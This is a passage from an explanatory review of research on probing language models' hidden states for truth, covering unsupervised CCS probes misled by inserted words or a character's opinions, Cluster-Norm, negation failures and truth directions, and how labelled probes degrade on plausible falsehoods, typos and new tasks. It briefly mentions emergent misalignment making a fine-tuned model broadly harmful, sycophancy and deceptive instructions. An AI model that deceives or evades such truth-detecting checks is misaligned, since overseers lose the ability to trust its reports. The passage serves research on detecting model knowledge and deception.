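The third experiment removed this shortcut by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to choose the topic of a text from two options. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, and explained that she avoids that answer because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for these texts, although they did well on all other topics. These probes differed from the accurate ones only in their random starting weights. The principal component and k-means mostly gave the right topic.

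This is the best evidence that CCS can pick up a character's view, but it comes from one model. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL were accurate throughout, and probes on T5-11B mainly learned to tell companies from everything else. Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on three smaller models and could not reproduce the effect. On Mistral-7B, none of their CCS probes gave Alice's answers, but the model's own output did follow hers, and its accuracy on company texts dropped from 96% to 39%. An unsupervised probe therefore recovered the right answer when the output was wrong, as its inventors had hoped. Laurito and colleagues suspect that the smaller models don't represent Alice's attitude prominently enough to affect what a probe learns.

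In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added no distraction. They used three prompts to give Chinchilla questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. The default prompt just asked whether an answer was true. The second told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, and the third attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. The unsupervised methods did poorly with the default prompt and better with the other two. The other models showed no such clear pattern.

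Any of these prompts would have been a reasonable choice, and without labels nobody could have told which worked best. Farquhar and colleagues add that the choice shouldn't matter if the methods detect knowledge. That doesn't quite follow, since an instruction to avoid myths could change what the model computes about a question. We can separate the two explanations by using a probe trained on labelled examples to check whether the information was equally available under all three prompts.

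### What a labelled probe did on the same prompts

Farquhar and colleagues also trained logistic regression with labels and reported that it worked well in all their experiments. But they tested it on the same questions they trained it on, so this is weak evidence.

Laurito and colleagues ran a better comparison by rebuilding the experiments for Mistral-7B, training probes on 70% of the questions and testing them on the rest. For the three prompts, they replaced TruthfulQA with a set of common claims because they found many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 50 probes.

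| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion | Default prompt | Literal prompt | Professor prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with labels | 94 | 85 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Principal component | 51 | 68 | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 53 | 56 | 66 | 73 | 76 |

The random words reduced CCS to little better than guessing, but logistic regression still reached 94%. The hidden states therefore contained the right answer in a form that a simple probe could read, and the unsupervised methods missed it. Likewise, the labelled probe scored 81% on each of the three prompts, so the information was about equally available, and the wording mainly affected how easily a method without labels could find it.

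Logistic regression ignored the added words because they were unrelated to the labels. A probe that classified reviews by the added word would have been wrong on half of the training reviews. If "banana" had ended 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones, a labelled probe could have reached 90% accuracy on the training data by using that word alone. Labels keep a probe from learning a distracting property only to the extent that the property varies independently of the labels.

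These results are a reason to use labels wherever people can supply good ones, as they can for the sentiment of a film review, but they don't show which approach is better for questions people can't answer. Farquhar and colleagues consider it unclear whether it is harder to make unsupervised methods identify the right property or to get accurate labels for models that know more than people do.

### Whether later methods will confuse the model with a character

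Future methods could test beliefs for more than consistency under negation. Farquhar and colleagues expect the extra conditions to rule out trivial distractions such as "banana", but they conjecture that such methods will still fail to distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. A character's beliefs can also be consistent, so consistency alone does not identify the model's own.

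Burns suggested that a model contains only a few properties that behave like truth, so researchers could find them all and then work out which one is the model's view. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, famous people and people with various superstitions helps a model predict text from the internet.

Some evidence suggests that models represent more than one view. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes linear probes trained on Mistral-7B's activations for stories in which the main character may be mistaken. Both the character's beliefs and those of an all-knowing observer could be decoded, though the observer's were easier to decode. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) notes that a truth probe may therefore find truth as judged from someone else's perspective.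 But the story probes were trained with labels for each view, so they show only that the activations contain information about both.

The historical role-play studied by Sturgeon and colleagues gives some reason for optimism, because it hardly changed the scores of a truth probe trained on labelled examples. The character's views still had some effect, since for all 15 characters the probe's scores fell less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for those the character would have rejected.

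Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad behaviour makes a model broadly harmful, had a larger effect than fine-tuning for role-play. In a Llama 3.3 70B model fine-tuned this way, false claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people behind them moved 0.28 of the way from the average false statement to the average true one, compared with 0.05 for the characters' beliefs after role-play fine-tuning.

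So a probe trained on plain facts seems to detect something more stable than the character the model is playing. Farquhar and colleagues have suggested that if a model stores its own view differently from the views it simulates, researchers might find the difference by studying its internal workings. But Sturgeon and colleagues had labels, and a method without them might still pick out a character's view. This conjecture is conceptually plausible but has little direct experimental support, since word-matching could explain the stated-opinion result and the unstated-opinion result appeared in only one model.

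### Two attempts to remove the distractions

EleutherAI goes beyond negation by also requiring that different wordings of a claim get the same score. This would rule out the word probe if the added word changed between wordings. For example, if "Are cats mammals?" ended in "banana" and "Do cats belong to the mammals?" ended in "shed", the word probe would give opposite answers to the same question. The requirement doesn't help if the same distraction appears in every wording. It also doesn't rule out a probe that tracks Alice's opinion, since she presumably thinks a review is positive however the question is phrased. In EleutherAI's own tests, the gain from this approach was small.

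Laurito and colleagues instead remove distractions before training the probe. Their method, Cluster-Norm, works in three steps:

1. It averages the two hidden states of each contrast pair. Whatever is opposite in the two versions cancels, including truth, and whatever they share remains. In the four-question example, the average is (1, 0, 0) for both "banana" pairs and (−1, 0, 0) for both "shed" pairs.
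2. It sorts the pairs into clusters according to these averages, here one for each word.
3. Within each cluster, it subtracts the average of the "Yes" versions from each of them, does the same for the "No" versions, and rescales the numbers by how much they vary. The "Yes" versions with "banana" are (1, 3, 1) and (1, 3, −1), with an average of (1, 3, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), so only truth remains.

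On Mistral-7B, Cluster-Norm raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% with random words, and from 56% to 77% with Alice's stated opinion. This closed a little over half of the gap to the labelled probe in the first case and nearly three quarters in the second. Cluster-Norm raised the accuracy of the principal-component method from 51% to 81% with random words, but only from 68% to 69% with Alice's opinion. Results on five other models were mostly similar, although on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, Cluster-Norm did worse than the usual subtraction when the prompts included Alice's opinion.

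Cluster-Norm made no real difference to the results with the three prompts, which had no added property to remove. Laurito and colleagues say that it does not separate a model's knowledge from simulated knowledge. The steps above suggest why. If a character's view differs between the two versions of a pair, as truth does, it cancels in the average, and the clustering can't detect it. The method also needs a distraction that sorts the pairs into distinct groups, and a property that varies gradually may not do so. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tried Cluster-Norm on some of their tests of unsupervised methods, which include sycophancy and political leaning, and it did not change their conclusions.

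### Checks to run on an unsupervised probe

Farquhar and colleagues propose their experiments as sanity checks for new methods. Together with the comparisons above, they suggest five things to do before relying on a probe trained without labels:

- Score untrained probes with random weights in the same way as the trained one, and use their accuracy as the floor instead of 50%.
- Train a labelled probe on the same hidden states and test it on held-out questions. If it does well and the unsupervised probe doesn't, the method has missed information that is there. This happened with T5-11B when Farquhar and colleagues asked it to choose topics: the unsupervised methods were at chance, while logistic regression could solve the task. If both do badly, the layer may be wrong, or the model may not have the information.
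- Insert a distracting property that has nothing to do with the right answer, and score the probe against both. It is best to try an opinion as well as a random word, since a method can resist one and fail on the other. Decide which end of the direction means "true" on questions without the distraction. Otherwise a probe that gives a character's wrong answer every time will look perfect after the reversal.
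- Use several prompts that someone might reasonably have chosen, and compare the answers to individual questions. Two prompts can give the same accuracy and still disagree on many questions.
- Train from many random starts and look at all the results. If half of the probes are always right and the other half always wrong, their average accuracy is 50%, the same as if they were all guessing.

Training the labelled probe and measuring accuracy both require labels, but researchers can run parts of the other checks on questions that nobody can answer. They know which word or opinion they inserted, so they can test whether the probe's answers follow it. They can also test whether the answers change with the prompt or the random initialization. A probe that fails any of these tests is unreliable, whatever the right answers are.

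## Testing a labelled probe on negated and compound statements

Inserting "not" into a statement reverses its truth value and changes very little else, so a probe that detects truth should reverse its classification. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this in 2023 on Meta's LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers.

They began by rebuilding SAPLMA, using Azaria and Mitchell's six topics and a seventh, capitals, which overlaps with the cities topic. They read the hidden state at each statement's last word in layers 52, 56 and 60. For each topic and layer they trained ten probes and kept the best, which raises the scores a little. The table gives the percentage of statements in each held-out topic that the probes classified correctly.

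| Held-out topic | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 72.9 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| Capitals | 96.7 | 97.3 | 97.0 |
| Cities | 86.9 | 88.2 | 86.7 |
| Companies | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Chemical elements | 69.4 | 79.2 | 75.5 |
| Scientific facts | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Inventions | 79.2 | 83.1 | 78.1 |

These scores are in the same range as Azaria and Mitchell's for Llama 2-7b. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated versions of some of the scientific facts and statements about companies. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

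| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Affirmative, other topics | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | Affirmative, other topics | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts | Affirmative, all topics, plus negated companies | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | Affirmative, other topics | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | Affirmative, other topics | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
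| Negated companies | Affirmative, all topics, plus negated facts | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would give roughly 50%. Probes trained without negations scored below that in five of six cases. A probe that ignored "not" would label each negated statement the same as the original and get only about 18% of the negated facts right. The actual scores were around 37 to 41%, between the 18% expected from ignoring "not" and the 50% expected from guessing.

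Adding one set of labelled negations to the training data brought every score above 50%, but not far above. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in slightly more general ones. That seems right for the original probes. The second round of training is weaker evidence, because the 550 negations about companies were only about 3% of a training set with some 16,000 affirmative statements. That set also contained the affirmative versions of the negated facts in the test. A network that had learned to label statements about the earth orbiting the sun as "true" would tend to get the negation wrong. The result shows that a few negations are not enough, but it doesn't show what a balanced training set would do.

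### How a probe can come out reversed

A score well below 50% on negated statements means that the probe can separate the true ones from the false ones but tends to swap the labels. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 if the city is in the country named and −2 if it isn't, whether or not the sentence contains "not".

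| Statement | Correct label | Hidden state | Score along (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan | False | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 2) | 3 |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | (1, −2) | −3 |

If we fit a difference-of-means probe to the two affirmative statements, we get (2, 4), which points the same way as (1, 2). With the cut-off at zero, the probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negations incorrectly. Its AUROC is 1 on the affirmative statements and 0 on the negations.

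The outcome depends on the size of the second number. If it were 1 or −1, the probe's direction would be (1, 1) and both negations would score 0, so the probe could not separate them. If it were 0.5 or −0.5, the direction would be (1, 0.5), and the true negation would score 0.75 and the false one −0.75. The same training procedure can therefore produce a probe that classifies negations correctly, reverses them or fails to separate them, depending on how strongly the model represents each property.

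Training on all four statements removes the problem. The average true hidden state is then (1, 0) and the average false one is (−1, 0), so the second number in their difference is 0.

### CCS on statements and their negations

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested CCS, using each plain statement and its negation as a contrast pair. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The lowest possible score is 50% when researchers pick the better of the two labellings.

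| Layer | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 50.2% |
| 56 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 56.8% |
| 60 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 55.2% |

At layers 56 and 60, the probes had learned to detect negation. Subtracting each group's average hidden state would largely prevent this in the one-line probe, since both groups then have the same average total before the sigmoid. But the probes in the table were small neural networks with 100 hidden units, which can also pick up differences in how the two groups are spread out. Other methods and settings did no better.

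### What the labels leave open

Levinstein and Herrmann expect that more varied training statements would produce better probes, but their deeper objection is that labels restrict which statements researchers can use. A probe learns to predict the label, and people can reliably label a statement only when its truth is beyond dispute. That excludes "France is hexagonal", "We are morally responsible for our choices" and any prediction about what a $15 minimum wage would do to unemployment.

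Among the statements that remain, truth coincides with many other properties. "Paris is in France" is true, but it is also commonly believed, easy to check online, found in textbooks and socially acceptable to say. A probe that detected any of these other properties would do just as well in training and on a held-out topic of the same kind. Such a property is a spurious feature if it correlates with truth in the training data but not in other data. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an image classifier trained on cows in grass and camels in sand, which may learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal.

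The classifier's developers can test it on a photograph of a cow on a beach. The equivalent test for a truth probe is a true statement that people don't believe or can't check, and somebody would still have to label it.

Leaving out labels removes the restriction on statements, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that logical consistency can't identify truth either. For any property, the probability that a statement is true and has the property, plus the probability that it is false or lacks the property, is 1. "True and commonly believed" therefore counts as consistent. However, CCS compares a statement with its negation, not with the claim that the statement is false or lacks the property. For an obscure fact, neither the statement nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so a probe for that property would give both a number near 0 and have a high loss. The argument works for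 CCS only where the training statements are widely known, or through the more general theorem that Farquhar and colleagues proved later.

Their last conceptual point is that good calibration, which researchers usually want from a classifier, is no evidence that a probe's output matches the model's own degree of confidence. Suppose a model in effect treats each of 100 similar statements as 95% certain, but only 70 of them are true. A labelled probe would learn to output 0.7, which is how often such statements are true, not how sure the model is of them.

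### Cleaner statements

Marks and Tegmark then tested simpler statements, because they found some of the earlier ones confusing. Theirs were about which country a large city is in, what a Spanish word means, and which of two numbers is larger, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Azaria and Mitchell's method had left common answers as a cue to whether a statement was true. Marks and Tegmark removed this cue by using each country as often in the false statements as in the true ones.

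Probes trained only on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than") classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly on LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. The two kinds of sentence share almost no words, so the probes are unlikely to have relied on vocabulary. Training on city statements together with their negations also improved the probes, mainly on negated translations.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that models represent something like "close association", which links Paris with France but not with Japan. This association would behave like the second number in the example above. In LLaMA-2-13B, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions, but in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds separated along the same direction. Larger models may therefore represent truth more abstractly.

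They took care to separate truth from likelihood. Inserting "not" into statements about translations, as with those about cities, reversed the correlation between truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned, from 0.95 to −0.89. They also trained probes on text with no factual claim, in which the last token was either the one the model ranked most likely or the one it ranked hundredth. These likelihood probes did well on plain translations but worse than chance on some datasets where truth and likelihood were opposed. A probe that does well on both kinds of dataset can't be reading likelihood alone, which answers one natural version of the objection.

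They also pushed the hidden states of Spanish translations along a candidate direction, with less clear results. The table shows how much pushing along difference-of-means directions changes the model's verdict, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch.

| Direction fitted to | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
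| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The directions fitted to facts clearly affect the model's output. But the likelihood direction did nearly as well at making the model treat false statements as true, and Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and likelihood almost coincide for these translations. Repeating the experiment on negated translations, where the two are opposed, would be a better test of which one the model uses.

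### One direction that holds and one that flips

It was still unclear whether a model has one truth direction or separate ones for affirmative and negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe each hidden state h with the formula

h ≈ μ + τg + τsf

Here μ is the average hidden state for the dataset, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction g always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction f does the same for affirmative statements, but with negated ones it is reversed and points from true to false. "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so τ and s are both −1 and the formula gives μ − g + f. If g is (1, 0), f is (0, 2) and μ is zero, the result is (−1, 2), as in the earlier table.

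They estimated both directions by least squares on Llama 3 8B, using equal numbers of statements from each of six topics. Classifying statements on an unseen topic along f got most affirmative ones right and almost all negated ones wrong. A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds a mixture of g and f, which explains the failure Levinstein and Herrmann observed. True and false number comparisons separate only along g, so the model seems to represent some statements without polarity.

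Bürger and colleagues used this to build a classifier that projects a hidden state onto g and onto a second direction separating affirmative from negated statements, then fits logistic regression to the two projections. It correctly classified 93.9% of affirmative and negated statements on unseen topics. Ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mixture of statements reached 94.5%, so balanced training data was enough to handle negation without the special classifier.

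CCS reached 82.3% in the same comparison, again using pairs of plain statements and their negations. It can therefore score well above chance on such pairs, despite its near-chance results on LLaMA 30b. Its results still varied much more between training runs than those of the labelled methods.

There is also good reason to train a probe on several topics, since a probe trained on only one can rely on features specific to that topic. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the hidden states, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it did not generalize to other topics.

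### Early layers, middle layers and weaker models

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on held-out statements of the same form. But on negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers, the probes began to rank negated statements well, although their training data contained none.

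The relative strength of the two directions changes along with this. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%, close to the 4 to 1 ratio in the worked example where the probe came out reversed. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. Bürger and colleagues had read layer 12 of a closely related model, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two-dimensional picture as a stage in the model's processing instead of a universal property.

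This explains a reversal in early layers but not the original reversal, because Levinstein and Herrmann read layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model. Their result must have another cause, such as the scarcity of negations in training, the older model, the messier statements or the way that model's final layers work.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failure on negated statements to the model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negations of the same facts. The probes generalised on none of six topics with Llama 2 7B, on four with Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five with Llama 3.1 70B and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. For the more capable models, the choice of probe made little difference. As a control, they randomised the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, and the AUROC on animal statements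 fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes weren't creating the truth direction themselves.

The trend is plausible, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe barely better than chance would pass. They also used only one layer per model. For Llama 3.1 8B it was layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong, so a later layer might have improved that model's score. Their comparison therefore can't fully show whether a low score comes from a weak model or a badly chosen layer.

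Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, picked layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, because affirmative statements separated well there. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.98 on affirmative facts but 0.08 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.95 on negated facts. Anyone who selects a layer using only affirmative statements could make the same choice and never notice that the direction reverses on negated ones.

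Vicidomini also took pairs of true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, and computed the main direction of their differences. This procedure needs no labels to find the line itself. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.16 with the general one. The salient feature here was the one that reverses under negation, and labels were needed to find the general direction.

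The general direction is easy to obtain with labels and a larger model. *Social Priors* (2026) reports fitting it to Qwen3-32B with four sets of 354 statements about cities and Spanish words, with two of the sets negated. The AUROC was 1.0 for both affirmative and negated statements. In 15 fine-tuned versions of the model, the AUROC on 200 held-out statements was between 0.94 and 1.00.

### "And", "or" and counting

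Compound statements are harder to classify. Bürger and colleagues trained on single statements, both affirmative and negated, and tested on sentences that joined two statements with "and" or "or". Their classifier got 75.1% right, logistic regression 70.2% and CCS 69.7%. Training on both affirmative and negated statements also improved the separation of true and false compound statements, so the general direction carries over to some extent.

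How much these scores reveal depends on the construction of the test. For their "and" sentences, Marks and Tegmark made each half true with probability 0.71, which makes the whole sentence true half of the time. Both halves are then false in about 9% of sentences, and exactly one is true in about 41%. Consider a probe that only adds up the truth of the two halves and guesses when they differ. It would be right in

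50% + 9% + ½ × 41% ≈ 79%

of cases without representing "and" at all. It would also have a perfect AUROC, because sentences with two true halves get the highest scores. The same sum ranks "or" sentences perfectly, and only the cut-off has to change. An accuracy of 75% is therefore no evidence that the model has worked out the truth of the whole sentence, and neither is a high AUROC. A more telling test would mix "and" and "or" sentences with exactly one true half and use a single cut-off for all of them.

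Bao and colleagues found an AUROC above 0.5 for all six topics on Llama 3.1 8B, with "or" harder than "and" on three of them. However, these tests used facts that had already appeared in training. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found that the best layer of the same model for compound and open-domain statements was 16, two layers later than for simple ones. On Gemma 2 9B, logistic regression fluctuated from layer to layer, while Bürger and colleagues' classifier was stable from layer 21 on.

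Poulis and colleagues went further with statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Even a probe trained on these five-city statements reached an AUROC of only 0.82. A probe trained on two-city lists, where checking both cities is enough, scored 0.57 on the five-city ones. Its score dropped as soon as the list had three cities. Arithmetic showed a similar pattern. Separation was good for one operation and much worse for two or three.

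They interpret this as a limit of truth directions, but they didn't check whether the model could answer these questions. If the model hasn't computed the count, it has no correct verdict for a probe to find. They also acknowledge that the longer lists make the sentences longer.

Asking the model to judge the statement also changed the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the direction for simple facts in early and middle layers became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. With the question added, probes trained on arithmetic with two operations carried over much better to facts about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96, but a probe fitted to bare statements can still fail when a question surrounds them.

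### How much of the objection is left

For simple facts, these replies largely answer the objection about negation. Researchers can train the probe on both affirmative and negated statements, read a middle layer of a reasonably capable model, and report the AUROC on negations separately, since an average could conceal a reversal. A probe that scores well on negations is not reading "true and contains no negation", and the work on likelihood rules out another explanation, that the probe is reading how likely the text is.

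None of the experiments rule out that the probes detect whether a statement is commonly believed rather than whether it is true, because they all use facts that informed people agree on. Marks and Tegmark concede this, and Bao and colleagues think their probes probably capture an overlap between accepted belief and fact. Researchers could address this part of the objection by testing probes on popular misconceptions with carefully checked labels, but not by improving accuracy on statements about cities and Spanish words.

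"Verifiable" is a harder case because a statement can get a trustworthy label only if somebody has been able to verify it. No labelled training set can therefore include a truth that nobody can check, so Levinstein and Herrmann's argument applies here in full. The nearest available test is to freeze a probe, record its readings on questions that are still open, and score them if someone later finds the answers.

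## Testing a labelled probe on realistic text, new wording and new tasks

A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can handle negation, at least in short, clearly written sentences about well-known facts. Labelled probes do worse on plausible falsehoods, sentences with typos or odd phrasing, and questions unlike any in the training set, all of which someone checking a model's own answers will encounter.

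### Plausible false statements

In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) first repeated the SAPLMA experiments on OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. They trained 20 probes per layer, whereas Azaria and Mitchell had averaged the results of three. The best layers reached 71.1% and 82.8% accuracy on held-out topics, almost exactly the original scores, so the original results were not due to chance variation between training runs.

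They then replaced the random swaps, which had produced falsehoods as easy as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", with more plausible ones. To find these, they used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a model finds a text. For a sentence whose N tokens have probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. The exponent averages over the tokens, so a sentence doesn't get a worse score just for being long. The procedure has three steps:

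1. Put every value from the table into the sentence template, and have the model under test compute the perplexity of each result.
2. Drop the fact unless the true sentence is among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, on the assumption that the model otherwise doesn't know it.
3. Draw the false sentence from those with a perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true one, favouring the lowest.

For Llama, this turned the false statement "Tantalum has the symbol Cs" into "Tantalum has the symbol Tm". About 1,600 statements on five topics remained for each model. The table gives the percentage accuracy of probes trained on the original statements, at layer 16 for Llama and layer 20 for OPT.

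| Test topic | Llama 2-7b, original falsehoods | Llama 2-7b, plausible falsehoods | OPT-6.7b, original falsehoods | OPT-6.7b, plausible falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 91.7 | 89.4 | 81.2 | 73.1 |
| Inventions | 88.5 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 62.3 |
| Chemical elements | 70.1 | 68.0 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Animals | 78.8 | 58.4 | 62.1 | 50.8 |
| Companies | 86.7 | 77.7 | 81.6 | 75.0 |
| Average | 83.2 | 74.5 | 71.9 | 64.8 |

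Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points on average. It fell most on statements about animals, but only about 115 of those were left, so the margin of error is about plus or minus nine points. Training on plausible falsehoods as well made little difference. Average accuracy rose to 76.9% for Llama and fell to 64.0% for OPT.

I still consider this a fairly good result for the probes. The false sentences often had lower perplexity than the true ones, so a probe that only detected likely text could not have reached 74%.

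### Sentences from the model under test

The probes did much worse on text that the models wrote themselves. Servedio and colleagues gave each model pub-quiz questions from the TriviaQA dataset and had it answer each one ten times in a full sentence. GPT-4o mini labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. The researchers kept only questions that a model got right about half the time. For example, Llama wrote both "Guinevere was married to Arthur" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere".

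This gave about 5,000 sentences per model from 14 quiz websites. Servedio and colleagues held out each website in turn and trained on the other 13. Average accuracy was between 55% and 60% on both models at every layer. Choosing a new cut-off did not help, though it had in the original study, so the problem here was how the probe ranked the sentences.

The probes were trained on the same kind of sentences, so a mismatch between tidy training data and messy test data can't explain the result. Servedio and colleagues suggest that trivia answers involve more nuanced facts than the earlier datasets do. They got similar results with questions from two other collections.

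Their choice of questions probably matters too. They treat a mixture of right and wrong answers as a sign that the model knows the fact but tends to hallucinate. A model that is guessing between two candidates would produce the same mixture. If Llama is undecided between Arthur and Lancelot, a probe that read its degree of belief perfectly would give both sentences about 0.5, and its accuracy would be close to chance. The experiment shows that SAPLMA is a poor error detector on questions where a small model gives both right and wrong answers, which is where an error detector would be most useful, but it is weaker evidence that the probe misreads beliefs.

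In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation. They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling information about a subject, and only indirectly whether the output is true. Some false answers draw on real associations with the subject, and their hidden states largely overlap with those of correct answers. False answers without such associations form separate clusters, which makes them easy to detect. The error about Lancelot's marriage looks hard to detect, since the model has many real associations between Lancelot and Guinevere. The claim that a zebra flies is much closer to the easily detected kind. If this explanation is right, the random swaps used with the early probes produced the falsehoods that are easiest to detect.

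### Typos, word order and translation

A statement can also become harder to classify when its form changes but the fact it expresses does not. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them into the word order of the Star Wars character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), and translated them into French and Spanish. They used ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, including Azaria and Mitchell's statements and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

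They trained new probes on each altered version and tested them on the same version. A probe trained on clean text may fail on typos just because it learned the wrong boundary. If a probe trained on text with typos also fails, the hidden states separate true from false statements less well, at least in a form this kind of probe can find.

They compared the alterations on a common scale, using the average perplexity of the altered statements to measure how far they are from the model's training text. For the OLMo models, whose training text is public, perplexity was closely related to how often a statement's word sequences occur in that text.

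On Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe, a SAPLMA-style network and a method based on the model's output all started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's statements. All three scores fell as perplexity rose, and the output-based method's score fell fastest. The SAPLMA-style network's score also fell on the other three datasets, where it had started at 0.75 or higher. Scores were higher when MMLU was restricted to questions the model answers correctly, but they fell at least as fast.

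Translation and negation didn't fit the pattern. Translation barely changed perplexity but lowered the AUROC more than that change would predict. Negation didn't reduce the SAPLMA-style network's performance, so Haller and colleagues attribute the earlier failures on negated statements to the trained probes rather than the models' hidden states.

How much a model has seen of a subject doesn't seem to determine how robust the results are. Results for statements about sociology and marketing held up well. History questions separated cleanly at first, but the separation deteriorated quickly, even though some of the questions had low initial perplexity. Their longer sentences may be part of the reason.

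The SAPLMA-style network's performance deteriorated fastest on Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the ten models, and hardly at all on Gemma 3 4B. Bao and colleagues had found the opposite trend for negation, with more capable models generalizing better. The two results don't contradict each other, because Bao and colleagues tested clean sentences with a different logical form, and Haller and colleagues mostly tested damaged ones. It's doubtful that the 70B model itself understands less when text is damaged, because robustness judged by model output improved slightly with size. Part of the decline may therefore come from the probe. The exact rates of decline need some caution, because Haller and colleagues report slopes of −1.76 in one analysis and −0.53 in another for the same network and model on MMLU.

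### What brittle wording means for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of coherence requires a probe's reading to stay the same when a claim is reworded. A person who believes that Paris is in France still believes it when someone writes "Pariss". If a probe's reading disappears when the name is misspelled, it is hard to call that reading a belief about Paris.

But a person might also fail to recognise a badly garbled sentence, and we wouldn't conclude that they had lost the belief. The model may store the fact robustly but fail to connect the damaged sentence to it. Some damage also changes the meaning. A typo in "Tantalum has the symbol Ta" can make the statement false, and its label would then be wrong. A fair comparison would have people judge the same altered sentences.

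Under either explanation, a middling score on unusual text doesn't mean that the model is undecided about the fact, and a low one doesn't mean that it disbelieves it. Anyone who applies a probe to informal text should first measure its AUROC on labelled text with similar spelling and phrasing. Retraining on such text may help the probe find a better boundary, but Haller and colleagues' probes had already been trained on it.

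### From one task to another

The probes discussed so far were tested on whether a single statement is true. Models also solve sums, complete stories and summarise articles, and a probe trained on one of these tasks may fail on another. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect a model's errors on one dataset and tested them on others. Many of the probes seemed to transfer, but most of this transfer disappeared once the researchers subtracted what a simpler method achieves, which is to detect some errors from how much probability the model gave to its own answer. The remaining transfer was mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two datasets that both require recalling facts, or two that both require common sense.

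*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) goes further and concludes that models have several incompatible representations of truth. Probes trained on different tasks pointed in quite different directions. Probes trained to favour using only a few of the numbers in a hidden state relied on largely different numbers for different tasks. Combining several probes did not produce reliable transfer across tasks.

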